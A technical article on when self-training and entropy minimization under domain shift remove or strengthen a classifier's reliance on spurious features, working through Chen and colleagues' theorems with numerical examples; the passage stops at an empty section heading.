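# Self-training under domain shift: when it removes reliance on spurious features and when it strengthens it

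## What is self-training under domain shift, and when is a feature spurious?

Self-training adapts a classifier to unlabeled data. The classifier predicts labels for the new examples, trains on those predictions as if they were correct, and repeats. This is attractive when labels are expensive and the data the classifier is used on differ from its training data, a difference called domain shift. *MAST* (2026), for instance, applies self-training to detecting wildlife sounds, where the unlabeled recordings may come from different sites and times than the labeled ones. In such cases, the classifier may have learned a cue that worked only in the labeled data. Self-training can either remove its reliance on that cue or strengthen it.

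In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate a spurious feature with a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on labeled photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network gets a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

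Real classifiers do something like this. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial recognition system that labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, while its top five labels for cows on a beach included "beach" and "seashore" but no cow. The paper also measures errors at scale on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The classifier had an error rate of 19% at locations it had seen in training and 41% at new locations, with the same species in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal roughly halved both rates, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at old ones. The camera-trap results therefore measure domain shift in general, and the scenery around the animal is only one part of it.

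Suppose the owner of the cow-and-camel classifier gets many unlabeled photographs with mixed backgrounds, including as many cows on sand as on grass. Self-training on these photographs sometimes makes the classifier stop using the background and use the animal's shape instead. This is puzzling, because nothing in the photographs marks the background as the wrong cue. An unlabeled photograph of a cow on sand is as compatible with sorting by landscape as with sorting by animal. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) note that nothing in the loss (the quantity that training makes small) or the algorithm explicitly forces the weight on the wrong cue to shrink. They also show that without further assumptions this weight can grow.

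### The basic loop

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that assigns labels to them. The labeled training data come from the source domain. The model has to work in the target domain, where only unlabeled data are available.

1. Train a classifier on the labeled source data.
2. Run it on the unlabeled target examples and record the class it predicts for each. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
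3. Train the classifier further on the target examples, with the pseudo-labels as the correct answers.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated classifier.

Versions differ in how often they update the pseudo-labels and whether they keep training on the source data. None of them uses the true target labels, so step 3 trains the model on mistakes made in step 2.

*Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) traces self-training to Yarowsky's 1995 work on distinguishing word senses. Lee (2013) brought it to deep networks in *Pseudo-Label*. His method labels each unlabeled example with the class that has the highest predicted probability, and recomputes that label at every weight update. With 100 labeled handwritten digits, this cut his network's test error from 21.9% to 16.2%.

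Entropy minimization is closely related to self-training. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a classifier that gives probability $p$ to one of two classes, it equals $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is about 0.69 at $p=0.5$, 0.33 at $p=0.9$ and zero at certainty. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio) proposed adding the average entropy on unlabeled examples to the training objective as a penalty. Minimizing it pushes each prediction toward certainty in the class it already favors, even if that class is wrong. Lee argued that training a model on its own pseudo-labels is in effect equivalent, and Chen and colleagues proved that the two coincide exactly if the pseudo-labels are updated after every gradient step, meaning each small adjustment of the weights.

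Grandvalet and Bengio noted that inputs alone carry no information about labels unless one assumes some relation between the two. They assumed that the classes form well-separated groups, so the border between classes should run through a sparsely populated region. They also tested a case where this is false, with two clusters of points and a true class boundary that cuts through the middle of each. The false assumption did not harm their method's results, because cross-validation (choosing a setting by its results on held-out labeled examples) reduced the weight of the entropy penalty almost to zero.

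That safeguard needs labeled examples from the target distribution, and under domain shift there aren't any. A classifier that relies on the landscape would score very well on validation photographs from the source distribution.

### Signal, spurious feature and margin

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers, which compute a score as a weighted sum of features. With two features the score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its sign gives the predicted class and its size the confidence, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. Let $x_1$ stand for the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and $x_2$ for the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). Here are the scores of two classifiers with invented weights:

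| Photograph | Weights (0.8, 0.6) | Weights (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cow on sand | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Camel on grass | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Camel on sand | −1.4 | −1.4 |

If every source cow stands on grass and every source camel on sand, no test on source data can distinguish a classifier that puts more weight on shape from one that puts more weight on background. On the mixed target photographs, the shape classifier is always right, though only by a small margin on half of them. The background classifier is right half the time, no better than guessing.

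Shape is a signal feature here (some papers say core or invariant feature) because it predicts the label in both domains. Background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the source domain but not, or much less, in the target domain. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one doesn't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Under both definitions, a feature is spurious relative to a pair of domains. Grass is a good cue if the classifier will only ever see cows in pastures. Chen and colleagues give a more serious example, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, where race correlates with the outcome because of how the sample was selected, but not in the population.

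Chen and colleagues use a strict version of the definition in their proofs, requiring the spurious feature to be statistically independent of both the label and the signal feature in the target domain. They split the target score into a part due to the signal feature, μ, and a part due to the spurious feature, whose standard deviation is σ.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, use a similar model, and it supplies two more quantities. Along the signal direction, one class sits at +γ and the other at −γ, in both domains. This distance γ from the midpoint is the margin. The spurious feature has $d_{sp}$ coordinates. In the source domain each of them equals the label exactly, and in the target domain each is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_sp, the spurious noise. (σ_sp belongs to the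 data, whereas σ also depends on the classifier and vanishes when the weight on the spurious feature does.)

In this model, a source-trained classifier goes wrong because its weight along the signal direction is proportional to γ, while its weight along the spurious direction is proportional to $\sqrt{d_{sp}}$. In the running example of Garg and colleagues, γ is 0.5 and there are 20 spurious coordinates, so the spurious direction gets about nine times the weight. More labeled source data would not change this, since the analysis already assumes an infinite amount. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds the same imbalance into an artificial cow-and-camel dataset by multiplying the animal features by 0.01 and leaving the background features at full size.

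Initial accuracy is the accuracy of the source-trained classifier on the target domain before any self-training. In the example of Garg and colleagues, with σ_sp equal to 1, it is about 52%, barely better than chance. *SPA++* (2025) treats accurate initial predictions as a general precondition of self-training. This is hard to check in practice, because measuring initial accuracy requires target labels, and self-training is used when those labels are unavailable.

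*SpurCon* (2026) defines a group as a combination of a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so cows on sand are one group and cows on grass another. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. If 95% of the animals in a collection stand on their usual ground, a classifier that uses only the ground has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

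### Why two older theories do not settle the matter

Theorists had tools for domain shift well before anyone analyzed self-training in this setting. The best known is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for finite samples, it reads

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda .$$

The left side is the target error of a classifier $h$, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its source error. λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. The middle term measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the kind under study, between how often the pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain. This measure is useful because one can estimate it from unlabeled data.

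We can apply the bound to the cows and camels, again with a perfect correlation in the source. Sorting by shape and sorting by background give the same answer on every source photograph but different answers on half of the target photographs, so the middle term is one half. λ is zero because sorting by shape makes no errors in either domain. Both classifiers have zero source error, so the bound guarantees each a target error of at most 50%. That is exactly the background classifier's true target error, but the bound is useless for the shape classifier, whose true target error is zero.

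Besides being loose, the bound depends on the classifier only through its source error. If self-training switched a classifier completely from using background to using shape, every term on the right-hand side would stay unchanged. This would be harmless if the distance between domains were small, but with a strong spurious correlation the distance is large by construction.

Importance weighting instead keeps the labeled source examples and weights each one by the ratio of how common such an input is in the target domain to how common it is in the source domain. Suppose the source correlation is 95% rather than perfect. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the source photographs and 25% of the target ones, so each gets a weight of 10. Training then proceeds as if on the target mixture, which works when the animals are clearly visible.

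Weighting the source examples, however, assumes covariate shift, meaning that an input has the same label probabilities in both domains. Chen and colleagues point out that a spurious correlation can violate this assumption. Suppose a photograph shows an animal on grass that is too blurred to identify. The animal is a cow with probability 95% in the source domain but 50% in the target domain. Weighting cannot correct this difference, because the classifier cannot distinguish one blurred animal on grass from another, so all of them get the same weight and 95% of them are still cows.

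Even where the assumption holds, reweighting can be impossible or require enormous weights. If the source correlation is perfect, the source data contains no cows on sand to reweight. With six independent background cues, each 95% reliable in the source and uninformative in the target, an animal that contradicted all six would need a weight of a million. Chen and colleagues cite this exponential growth with dimension as a drawback of such methods. Their own guarantees depend on the target distribution and a decent starting classifier, not on the density ratio.

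Some recent analyses address self-training directly but assume that the pseudo-labels improve. *MAST*, for example, includes a proposition that the effective training distribution approaches the target distribution as the pseudo-labels improve in quality and coverage. The proposition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the pseudo-labels improve when the first batch comes from a classifier that relies on the landscape.

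### Two outcomes

Self-training on the mixed photographs can reduce the weight on the background to zero, as Chen and colleagues proved for linear models under certain conditions. It can also increase that weight until the background determines every prediction and target accuracy is near 50%. The invented weights above suggest that the starting points for these two outcomes can be close together. With weights (0.8, 0.6), the pseudo-labels match the animal in every photograph, but changing the weights to (0.6, 0.8) makes them all match the background.

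Whether self-training removes or strengthens reliance on a spurious feature depends on the margin, the initial accuracy and the distribution of the spurious feature in the target domain. These factors are hard to separate. In the model of Garg and colleagues, a larger γ or a smaller σ_sp also raises the initial accuracy, so an experiment that varies the ratio γ/σ_sp also varies the initial accuracy.

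Both groups of theorists also assume a shape for the spurious feature's distribution, treating it as Gaussian noise in the target domain, a single smooth hump around zero, whereas grass and sand form two separate clumps. The thorough mixing of backgrounds is also an assumption. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) note in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that pseudo-labels can inherit a spurious correlation both from the labeled data used to train the first classifier and from the unlabeled data it labels. If most cows in the unlabeled photographs still stand on grass, shape and background seldom point to different labels, so the choice between them matters for fewer photographs.

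## How can training on its own guesses change which features a model uses?

Training a classifier on a pseudo-labeled photograph adjusts each weight slightly so that the classifier's output fits the label better. The weight on the background can rise on one photograph and fall on the next, so its overall change depends on which photographs move it most. Chen and colleagues analyze this for a linear classifier with score $t=w_1^\top x_1+w_2^\top x_2$, where $x_1$ contains the signal features and $x_2$ the spurious ones.

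### One training step

They use the loss $\exp(-\hat y t)$, where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, +1 or −1. The loss is small if the score agrees strongly with the label and large if it disagrees. Since the pseudo-label is the sign of the current score, $\hat y t$ equals $|t|$ and the loss on a freshly labeled example is $\exp(-|t|)$. One gradient step of size η on that example changes the weights to

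$$w+\eta\,e^{-|t|}\,\hat y\,x .$$

For entropy minimization, Chen and colleagues use $\exp(-|t|)$ in place of the entropy, which gives the same gradient as pseudo-labeling. A tiny change in the weights doesn't flip the sign of a nonzero score $t$, so the sign acts as a constant when we differentiate $\exp(-|t|)$, just as a fixed pseudo-label would. The two methods are therefore equivalent as long as the pseudo-labels are recomputed after every step (their Proposition 2.1).

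The form of the loss matters. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) lists what other losses become when the sign of the score $t$ replaces the true label. The exponential loss becomes exactly $\exp(-|t|)$, while the square loss becomes $\tfrac12(1-|t|)^2$, which penalizes scores beyond ±1 as overconfident.

Because $\exp(-|t|)$ falls whenever all the weights grow by the same factor, Chen and colleagues rescale the weight vector to length 1 after every step. Training can then lower $\exp(-|t|)$ only by changing the weights relative to one another.

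### Why photographs push in opposite directions

In the cow and camel example, coded as before, suppose the background has a weight of 1 and the shape of a clearly visible cow contributes 2 to the score. The score is then 3 on grass and 1 on sand, so the pseudo-label is "cow" both times. Ignoring the step size, the update from the grass photograph raises the background weight by $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. The update from the sand photograph lowers it by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, because the label is +1 and the background is −1. Together, the two updates lower the weight by about 0.32.

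A blurred animal's shape might contribute only 0.2 to the score. On grass the score is then 1.2, the pseudo-label is "cow", and the update raises the background weight by 0.30. On sand the score is −0.8, so the pseudo-label switches to "camel". The label and background are now both −1, so the update raises the background weight again, by 0.45. Together, the two images raise it by 0.75.

Training on the clear photographs therefore teaches the classifier to ignore the background, while training on the blurred ones teaches it to use the background more. When the cow is clear, its shape determines the label, and the photograph whose background contradicts the shape has the less confident prediction and hence the larger gradient. When the animal is blurred, the background determines the label, so training on that label can only strengthen the classifier's reliance on the background.

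### The average over the spurious feature

Chen and colleagues replace the two backgrounds with Gaussian noise. For a single example, μ is then $w_1^\top x_1$, and $\sigma^2=w_2^\top\Sigma_2w_2$, where $\Sigma_2$ is the covariance matrix of the spurious features in the target domain. The loss for a given μ, averaged over everything the spurious feature might have been, is

$$g_\sigma(\mu)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\left[e^{-|\mu+z|}\right],$$

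and its derivative in σ is $q_\sigma(\mu)$. If $q_\sigma(\mu)$ is positive, more noise from the spurious feature means more loss, and gradient descent reduces the noise by shrinking $w_2$. If it is negative, noise lowers the loss and $w_2$ grows.

Far from the decision boundary, q is positive. On each side of zero, $\exp(-|t|)$ is convex, meaning that it lies below any chord between two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, its average over a spread of inputs on one side is therefore larger than its value at the average input. A score of exactly 2 has a loss of 0.14, while a score that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 has an average loss of 0.21.

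The effect reverses at the decision boundary, where the loss curve peaks. A score of 0 has the maximum loss of 1, but a score of +1 or −1 has a loss of only 0.37. Noise that pushes a score near the boundary away from 0 therefore lowers the loss, and the prediction becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

Chen and colleagues print an exact expression for q in terms of error functions. It simplifies to

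$$q_\sigma(\mu)=\sigma\left(g_\sigma(\mu)-2\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In words, q is σ times the difference between the average loss and twice the Gaussian density of the score at zero. This is because widening Gaussian noise changes the average of any function at a rate of σ times its average second derivative. The second derivative of $\exp(-|t|)$ is $\exp(-|t|)$ everywhere except at zero, where the slope drops from +1 to −1. The first term is the increase in loss from noise on the convex sides, and the second is the decrease from moving scores off the peak.

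### Where the sign changes

For every σ there is a value of |μ| below which q is negative and above which it is positive. Chen and colleagues don't compute it. They give a bound that is sufficient for a positive q,

$$r(\sigma)=\sigma^2+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt\pi\,\sigma}}\qquad\text{for }\sigma\le\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt\pi},$$

and $2\sigma^2$ for larger σ. At σ = 0.5 this bound is about 1.21, but solving $q=0$ numerically puts the actual sign change at about 0.76. The gap arises partly because their lemma guarantees more than a positive sign: beyond r(σ), q is at least a quarter of $\sigma e^{-|\mu|}$. All the values in this table are numerical evaluations of the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

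| σ | Sign of q changes at \|μ\| | Bound r(σ) | How often noise flips the pseudo-label at the sign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.52 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 2.28 | 5.93 | 12.7% |

According to the last column, at σ = 0.5 an example pushes the model to rely less on the spurious feature only if that feature would overrule the signal in fewer than about 6% of cases, so an example whose pseudo-label follows the signal 90% of the time still pushes the model to rely on it more.

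The pushes also differ in size. At σ = 0.5, q is −0.45 for an example with μ = 0. It peaks at about 0.13 near |μ| = 1.3 and falls to 0.03 at |μ| = 3, because the gradient is close to zero when a prediction is confident. One example at the boundary therefore cancels about sixteen examples at |μ| = 3, so self-training can go wrong even when the starting classifier is accurate.

The direction of the gradient depends on the average of q over the target data. Averaging the closed form gives a simple condition. The mean of $g_\sigma(\mu)$ is the total loss $L(w)$, and the mean of the Gaussian densities is the density of all target scores at zero, call it $f(0)$. So the gradient step shrinks the spurious weight exactly when

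$$L(w)>2f(0).$$

This resembles Grandvalet and Bengio's assumption that the boundary between classes runs through a sparsely populated region, but here the current classifier's boundary has to run through one. A low loss doesn't help by itself, because when most scores are very confident, $L(w)$ is small and even a low density of examples at the boundary can exceed it.

The condition also helps explain how unlabeled photographs can reveal the wrong cue. Neither side of it involves labels, so one could estimate both from unlabeled scores. The two kinds of feature differ in the shape of their distributions. The signal puts the two classes in separate groups on either side of zero, while the spurious feature blurs each group. Removing the blur lowers the loss if the groups are far enough apart. The derivation assumes that the spurious part is Gaussian and independent of the signal.

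### From the noise back to the weights

The classifier doesn't adjust σ directly, so one more application of the chain rule is needed. Differentiating $\sigma^2=w_2^\top\Sigma_2w_2$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial w_2}=\frac{\Sigma_2w_2}{\sigma}.$$

Chen and colleagues print $2\Sigma_2w_2$, which is the derivative of $\sigma^2$ rather than $\sigma$. The error changes how fast the length of $w_2$ changes but not whether it falls, because both versions multiply the average of q by a positive number.

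If the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other, a step multiplies each one's weight by 1 minus an amount proportional to the average of q and to that feature's variance in the target domain. The weights either all shrink or all grow, and they change fastest for the features that vary most. If a spurious feature has no variance around zero in the target data, its weight doesn't change.

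Moving μ away from zero always lowers $g_\sigma(\mu)$, so a small gradient step always lengthens the signal weights $w_1$. If the average of q is positive, the step also shrinks $w_2$. Rescaling the weights to length 1 then still leaves $w_1$ longer and $w_2$ shorter than before the step.

If the average of q is negative, both weights grow, and reliance on the background increases only if $w_2$ grows by a larger proportion than $w_1$. For example, suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier table, and shape is still ±1, but the background is now Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Then μ is ±0.8, σ is 0.6 and q is about −0.04. A gradient step of size 0.1 takes the weights to (0.834, 0.604), and rescaling takes them to (0.810, 0.586). Reliance on the background has fallen, even though its weight rose before rescaling. A positive average of q is therefore sufficient for removal but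 not necessary.

If the signal contributes very little to the scores, the ratio of the two weights' proportional growth rates equals the ratio of their features' mean squares. In the model of Garg and colleagues, these mean squares are γ² for the signal and σ_sp² for each spurious coordinate. With their values of γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, and a source classifier that barely uses the signal, the spurious weights would start growing about four times as fast proportionally as the signal weight under this loss.

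Wang and Wibisono study gradient descent without the rescaling. One of their results covers a target domain with no noise, where every feature other than the signal is always zero, so pseudo-label updates change only the signal weight. With the square loss, the signal weight settles at a finite value (if it converges), so the other weights keep a fixed share. With the exponential or logistic loss, they prove that the classifier approaches the best direction, though only at a rate of log *T* after *T* steps. The signal weight can keep growing under these losses, so the share of the other weights can vanish even though they never change.

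### How good a stand-in is exp(−|t|)?

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the formula given earlier for a prediction with probability *p*. Chen and colleagues describe $\exp(-|t|)$ as equal to entropy up to a constant factor, but that holds only over a limited range of scores. Entropy is 0.69 times $\exp(-|t|)$ at a score of 0 and about 6 times at a score of 5, and the ratio continues to grow roughly as $1+|t|$.

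The two losses differ more near zero, where $\exp(-|t|)$ has a sharp peak and Shannon entropy has a rounded top. Shannon entropy is concave for scores between about −1.54 and 1.54, or a confidence below 82%, and noise in that range lowers the entropy however small σ is. With $\exp(-|t|)$ and σ = 0.1, an example needs a signal score of only 0.21 to push the spurious weight down. An example with a signal score of 1 would therefore push that weight down under $\exp(-|t|)$ but up under Shannon entropy. Rescaling may still favor the signal under both losses, but the sign of q can differ between them.

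The stand-in, $\exp(-|t|)$, is much closer to what training minimizes with hard pseudo-labels and log-loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the label. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) show in *Do not trust what you trust* that such training minimizes the min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the largest predicted probability. (Chen and colleagues also use the term "min-entropy objective", but they mean minimizing Shannon entropy.) For two classes, the min-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-|t|})$, where $t$ is the score. Like the stand-in, it peaks at zero and is convex on each side, and it is always between 0.69 and 1 times $\exp(-|t|)$. The account of opposing pushes therefore applies to it with only the numbers changed.

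Mishra and colleagues study methods that take the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and train on a heavily altered copy. This is equivalent to minimizing min-entropy when both copies get the same predicted class, which after some iterations was true of more than 80% of the unlabeled images used in training. They point out that the gradient of Shannon entropy is small for uncertain predictions, whereas min-entropy pushes those predictions hard from the start, so early mistakes become difficult to undo. Both methods drive predictions to certainty, consistent with Lee's remark that pseudo-labels are in effect equivalent to entropy minimization, but they treat uncertain examples differently during training.

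A reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues raised this point, calling the losses non-standard and asking for an analysis of log-loss and a formal link between $\exp(-|t|)$ and entropy. The paper instead reports an experiment on handwritten digits with artificial colors. Training a neural network on $\exp(-|t|)$ had the same effect on target accuracy as training on entropy, and the two losses fell together. This is reassuring for this dataset, but the losses could still differ on data with many examples at moderate scores.

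### Looking for the mechanism in a neural network

The same colored digits allow a more direct check. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and color is the spurious feature. In the target domain, color varies as Gaussian noise, as in the theory. Chen and colleagues colored each gray test image at random 1,000 times and recorded the network's output each time. The mean and standard deviation of an image's outputs correspond to μ and σ in the theory. If the mechanism carries over, self-training should leave the sign of the mean unchanged, move the mean further from zero, and reduce the standard deviation.

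All three held for 9,251 of 10,000 test images. This is decent evidence, because a network that only scaled up its outputs would have increased the standard deviation along with the mean. But it compares the network before and after training, so it does not show which images produced the change.

Self-training corrected 349 images, 271 of which fit the pattern. It also turned 86 correct predictions into wrong ones, 45 of which also fit the pattern. The mechanism should produce some losses like these. When the mean output for an image is on the wrong side of zero, the network can still classify the image correctly if its color pushes the score to the correct side. When self-training removes the influence of the color, the prediction becomes wrong.

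## Under what conditions is removal of the spurious feature proven?

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about the gradient steps described above. Theorem 3.2 covers a target domain with one Gaussian per class and guarantees that training ends at the most accurate linear classifier. Theorem 3.1 allows much more general signals but guarantees only that the spurious weight goes to zero. Both assume a linear classifier, a Gaussian spurious feature that is independent of the label and the signal, the loss $\exp(-|t|)$, and rescaling after every step.

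### Two Gaussian classes

In Theorem 3.2 the two labels are equally common. The signal is a single number, Gaussian with mean γ for one class and −γ for the other, and with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The spurious features have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_2$. Rescaling keeps the weight vector at length $R$. Let $\tilde\sigma_{\min}$ and $\tilde\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest standard deviations of the noise in any direction, including the signal's own noise. (The paper defines them as eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances, but the proof uses them as standard deviations.)

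The theorem requires the source-trained classifier to have a target error of at most

$$\rho=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{r(R\tilde\sigma_{\max})}{\sqrt2\,R\tilde\sigma_{\min}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the bound from the previous section. In words, ρ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $r(R\tilde\sigma_{\max})/(R\tilde\sigma_{\min})$. If the condition holds and the step size is small enough, then for any ε > 0 self-training reaches

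$$\|w_2\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad w_1\ge\sqrt{R^2-\varepsilon^2}$$

within $O(\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ steps. Almost all the weight is then on the signal.

The accuracy requirement rules out the failure in Example 3.1 of the paper, where the classifier is right only half the time. In that example, $w_1=0$ and every score is noise around zero, so self-training increases the spurious weight. In the Gaussian model, accuracy depends on $w_1\gamma$ divided by the noise in the score, so an error below ρ guarantees that $w_1\gamma$ exceeds $r(R\tilde\sigma_{\max})$. Above this threshold, extra noise always raises the loss.

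### One step, repeated

The proof of Theorem 3.2 tracks the two weights through a single step. The signal weight rises, because moving scores away from zero lowers the loss. For the spurious weight, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\langle\nabla_{w_2}L,\,w_2\rangle\ge c\,\|w_2\|^2$$

for some constant $c>0$. The gradient therefore has a component along $w_2$, and subtracting the gradient shortens $w_2$. The squared length after a step of size η is

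$$\|w_2\|^2-2\eta\langle\nabla_{w_2}L,w_2\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla_{w_2}L\|^2\le(1-2\eta c+\eta^2C)\,\|w_2\|^2 ,$$

since the gradient itself is at most proportional to $w_2$. For small η the factor in brackets is below 1.

Rescaling doesn't undo this, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. The argument also applies again after each step, because $w_1\gamma$ has grown and the threshold $r(R\tilde\sigma_{\max})$ already allows for the largest noise that any weight vector of length $R$ can produce. By induction, $w_2$ shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, which explains the logarithm in the number of steps. If each step removed 1% of the remaining spurious weight, it would take about 460 steps to reduce it a hundredfold and another 460 to do so again.

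A finite sample gives only an approximate gradient. Chen and colleagues show that $O(\varepsilon^{-4}\log\frac1\delta)$ unlabeled examples are enough to reach $\|w_2\|\le\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The fourth power arises because, when $w_2$ has length $\varepsilon$, the inner product that makes it shrink is of order $\varepsilon^2$, and the sampling error has to be smaller than that. Sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the required $n$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and halving $\varepsilon$ takes sixteen times as much data. The $O(\cdot)$ omits constants that depend on the distribution, including the number of features. The appendix proves the finite-sample step only for starts with $\|w_2\|\le0.5$, a restriction missing from the statements of the theorems.

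### More general signals

Theorem 3.1 replaces the two Gaussians with a mixture of $K$ components in any number of dimensions. Each component must be sliced α-log-concave and sliced β-log-smooth. "Sliced" means the condition applies to the component's one-dimensional projection onto every direction. Log-concavity requires the projection's log-density to curve downward everywhere, with a second derivative of at most −α, so the component has one peak and can't be too wide. Log-smoothness requires the second derivative to stay between −β and β, so the component can't be too narrow or have sharp edges. A Gaussian with variance $s^2$ has α = β = $1/s^2$. Chen and colleagues also give the example of a density proportional to $\exp(-x^2+\cos x)$, which has α = 1 and β = 3.

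Let τ be the share of the smallest component and κ a number that depends only on α and β. The theorem then assumes:

- Some classifier with no spurious weight has a loss of at most τκ. This is the separation assumption, because a low loss requires every component to lie far from the decision boundary.
- The source-trained classifier has a signal weight $\|w_1\|\ge\frac12$ when the whole weight vector has length 1.
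- The spurious part of its score has a variance σ² of at most a small constant times the minimum of 1, α/β², 1/β and a term involving log β. (The printed term, $|\log\beta|/\beta$, is zero at β = 1 and would forbid any spurious weight there, so it is probably a misprint for $1/(\beta|\log\beta|)$.)
- The source-trained classifier itself has a loss of at most τκ.

If the loss is also a smooth function of the weights, self-training reaches $\|w_2\|\le\varepsilon$ in $O(\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ steps, with the same sample size as before.

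The minimum signal weight and the limit on σ² exclude classifiers that initially rely mostly on the spurious feature. The conditions on shape exclude a less obvious failure, Example 3.2 in the paper, in which the classifier is accurate and its loss is low. In a version with invented numbers, 99% of the examples have a signal score of ±10 and 1% have a score of exactly 0, with σ = 0.5. The classifier has an accuracy of 99.5% and a loss of about 0.007. But the confident examples have almost no gradient, and the ambiguous 1% push the spurious weight up about 175 times as hard as the other 99% push it down.

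This example has no data points of moderate confidence, which push hardest toward removing the spurious feature. Log-smoothness guarantees that some exist, because the density has to rise gradually from the boundary to the peak. The factor τ also helps exclude the example. If the ambiguous 1% count as a component of their own, τ is 0.01 and the loss of 0.007 is 0.7τ, far above the threshold τκ. A total loss below τκ implies a loss below κ on each component, so a low loss on a common component can't mask a high loss on a rare one. This also lets Chen and colleagues reduce the proof to $K=1$.

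For a single component, the proof compares the loss with $p(0)$, the density of signal scores at the decision boundary. The previous section showed that the spurious weight shrinks when the loss is large relative to the density of scores at zero. Chen and colleagues prove that a component with a low enough loss satisfies

$$L(w)\ge C\,p(0)^{\,1-\alpha/4\beta}$$

for a constant $C$. The exponent is below 1, so as $p(0)$ falls, the loss falls more slowly. Once $p(0)$ is small enough, the examples of moderate confidence outweigh those at the boundary. The rest is the same induction as before. The signal weight doesn't fall, σ doesn't rise, and the loss stays below κ, so the argument applies again at the next step.

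### How strict are the conditions?

Chen and colleagues call the required starting classifier "decently accurate" and treat κ as a constant, but they don't evaluate either threshold. Their formulas give much stricter requirements than that description suggests.

The most favorable case for Theorem 3.2 is noise with the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction, so the noise in the score always has standard deviation $Rs$. The middle column below gives the initial accuracy that the theorem requires, computed numerically because the paper gives no values. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracies at which $q$ changes sign, converted from the previous section's table.

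| Noise in the score, $Rs$ | Accuracy required by Theorem 3.2 | Accuracy above which q is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 87.3% |

The requirement is at least about 99.2% for any choice of $R$, and it is stricter when the variances are unequal. If the largest standard deviation is twice the smallest, the permitted error is less than one in a million.

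Theorem 3.1 is far stricter. For α = β = 1, which means Gaussian components with variance 1, κ is about 10⁻¹². With two equally common components, the loss can be that low only if each component's mean lies more than 28 standard deviations from the decision boundary. For the paper's own non-Gaussian example, with α = 1 and β = 3, κ is around 10⁻⁴⁷. (The appendix misstates a Gaussian integral that enters the calculation of κ, so only the orders of magnitude mean anything.)

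The inequality for the loss helps explain why κ is so small. With α = β the exponent is 3/4, so as $p(0)$ shrinks, the ratio of the loss to $p(0)$ grows only like $p(0)^{-1/4}$. The proof requires this ratio to be large enough to cover the error from its other approximations, so $p(0)$ has to be very small.

These thresholds are poor estimates of where self-training starts to fail, as the paper's own simulation illustrates. Its inputs have two signal coordinates and two spurious ones, all with unit noise in the target domain. The source-trained classifier had a target accuracy of 95.9%. Self-training raised it to 97.5%, the maximum possible on this data, and reduced the weights on the two spurious coordinates from 0.33 to 0. Theorem 3.2 would have required a starting accuracy of 99.4%, which is above that maximum. Theorem 3.1 would have required an initial loss below 10⁻¹², but the actual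 loss was about 0.25 (computed from the reported accuracy).

### When does the starting accuracy matter?

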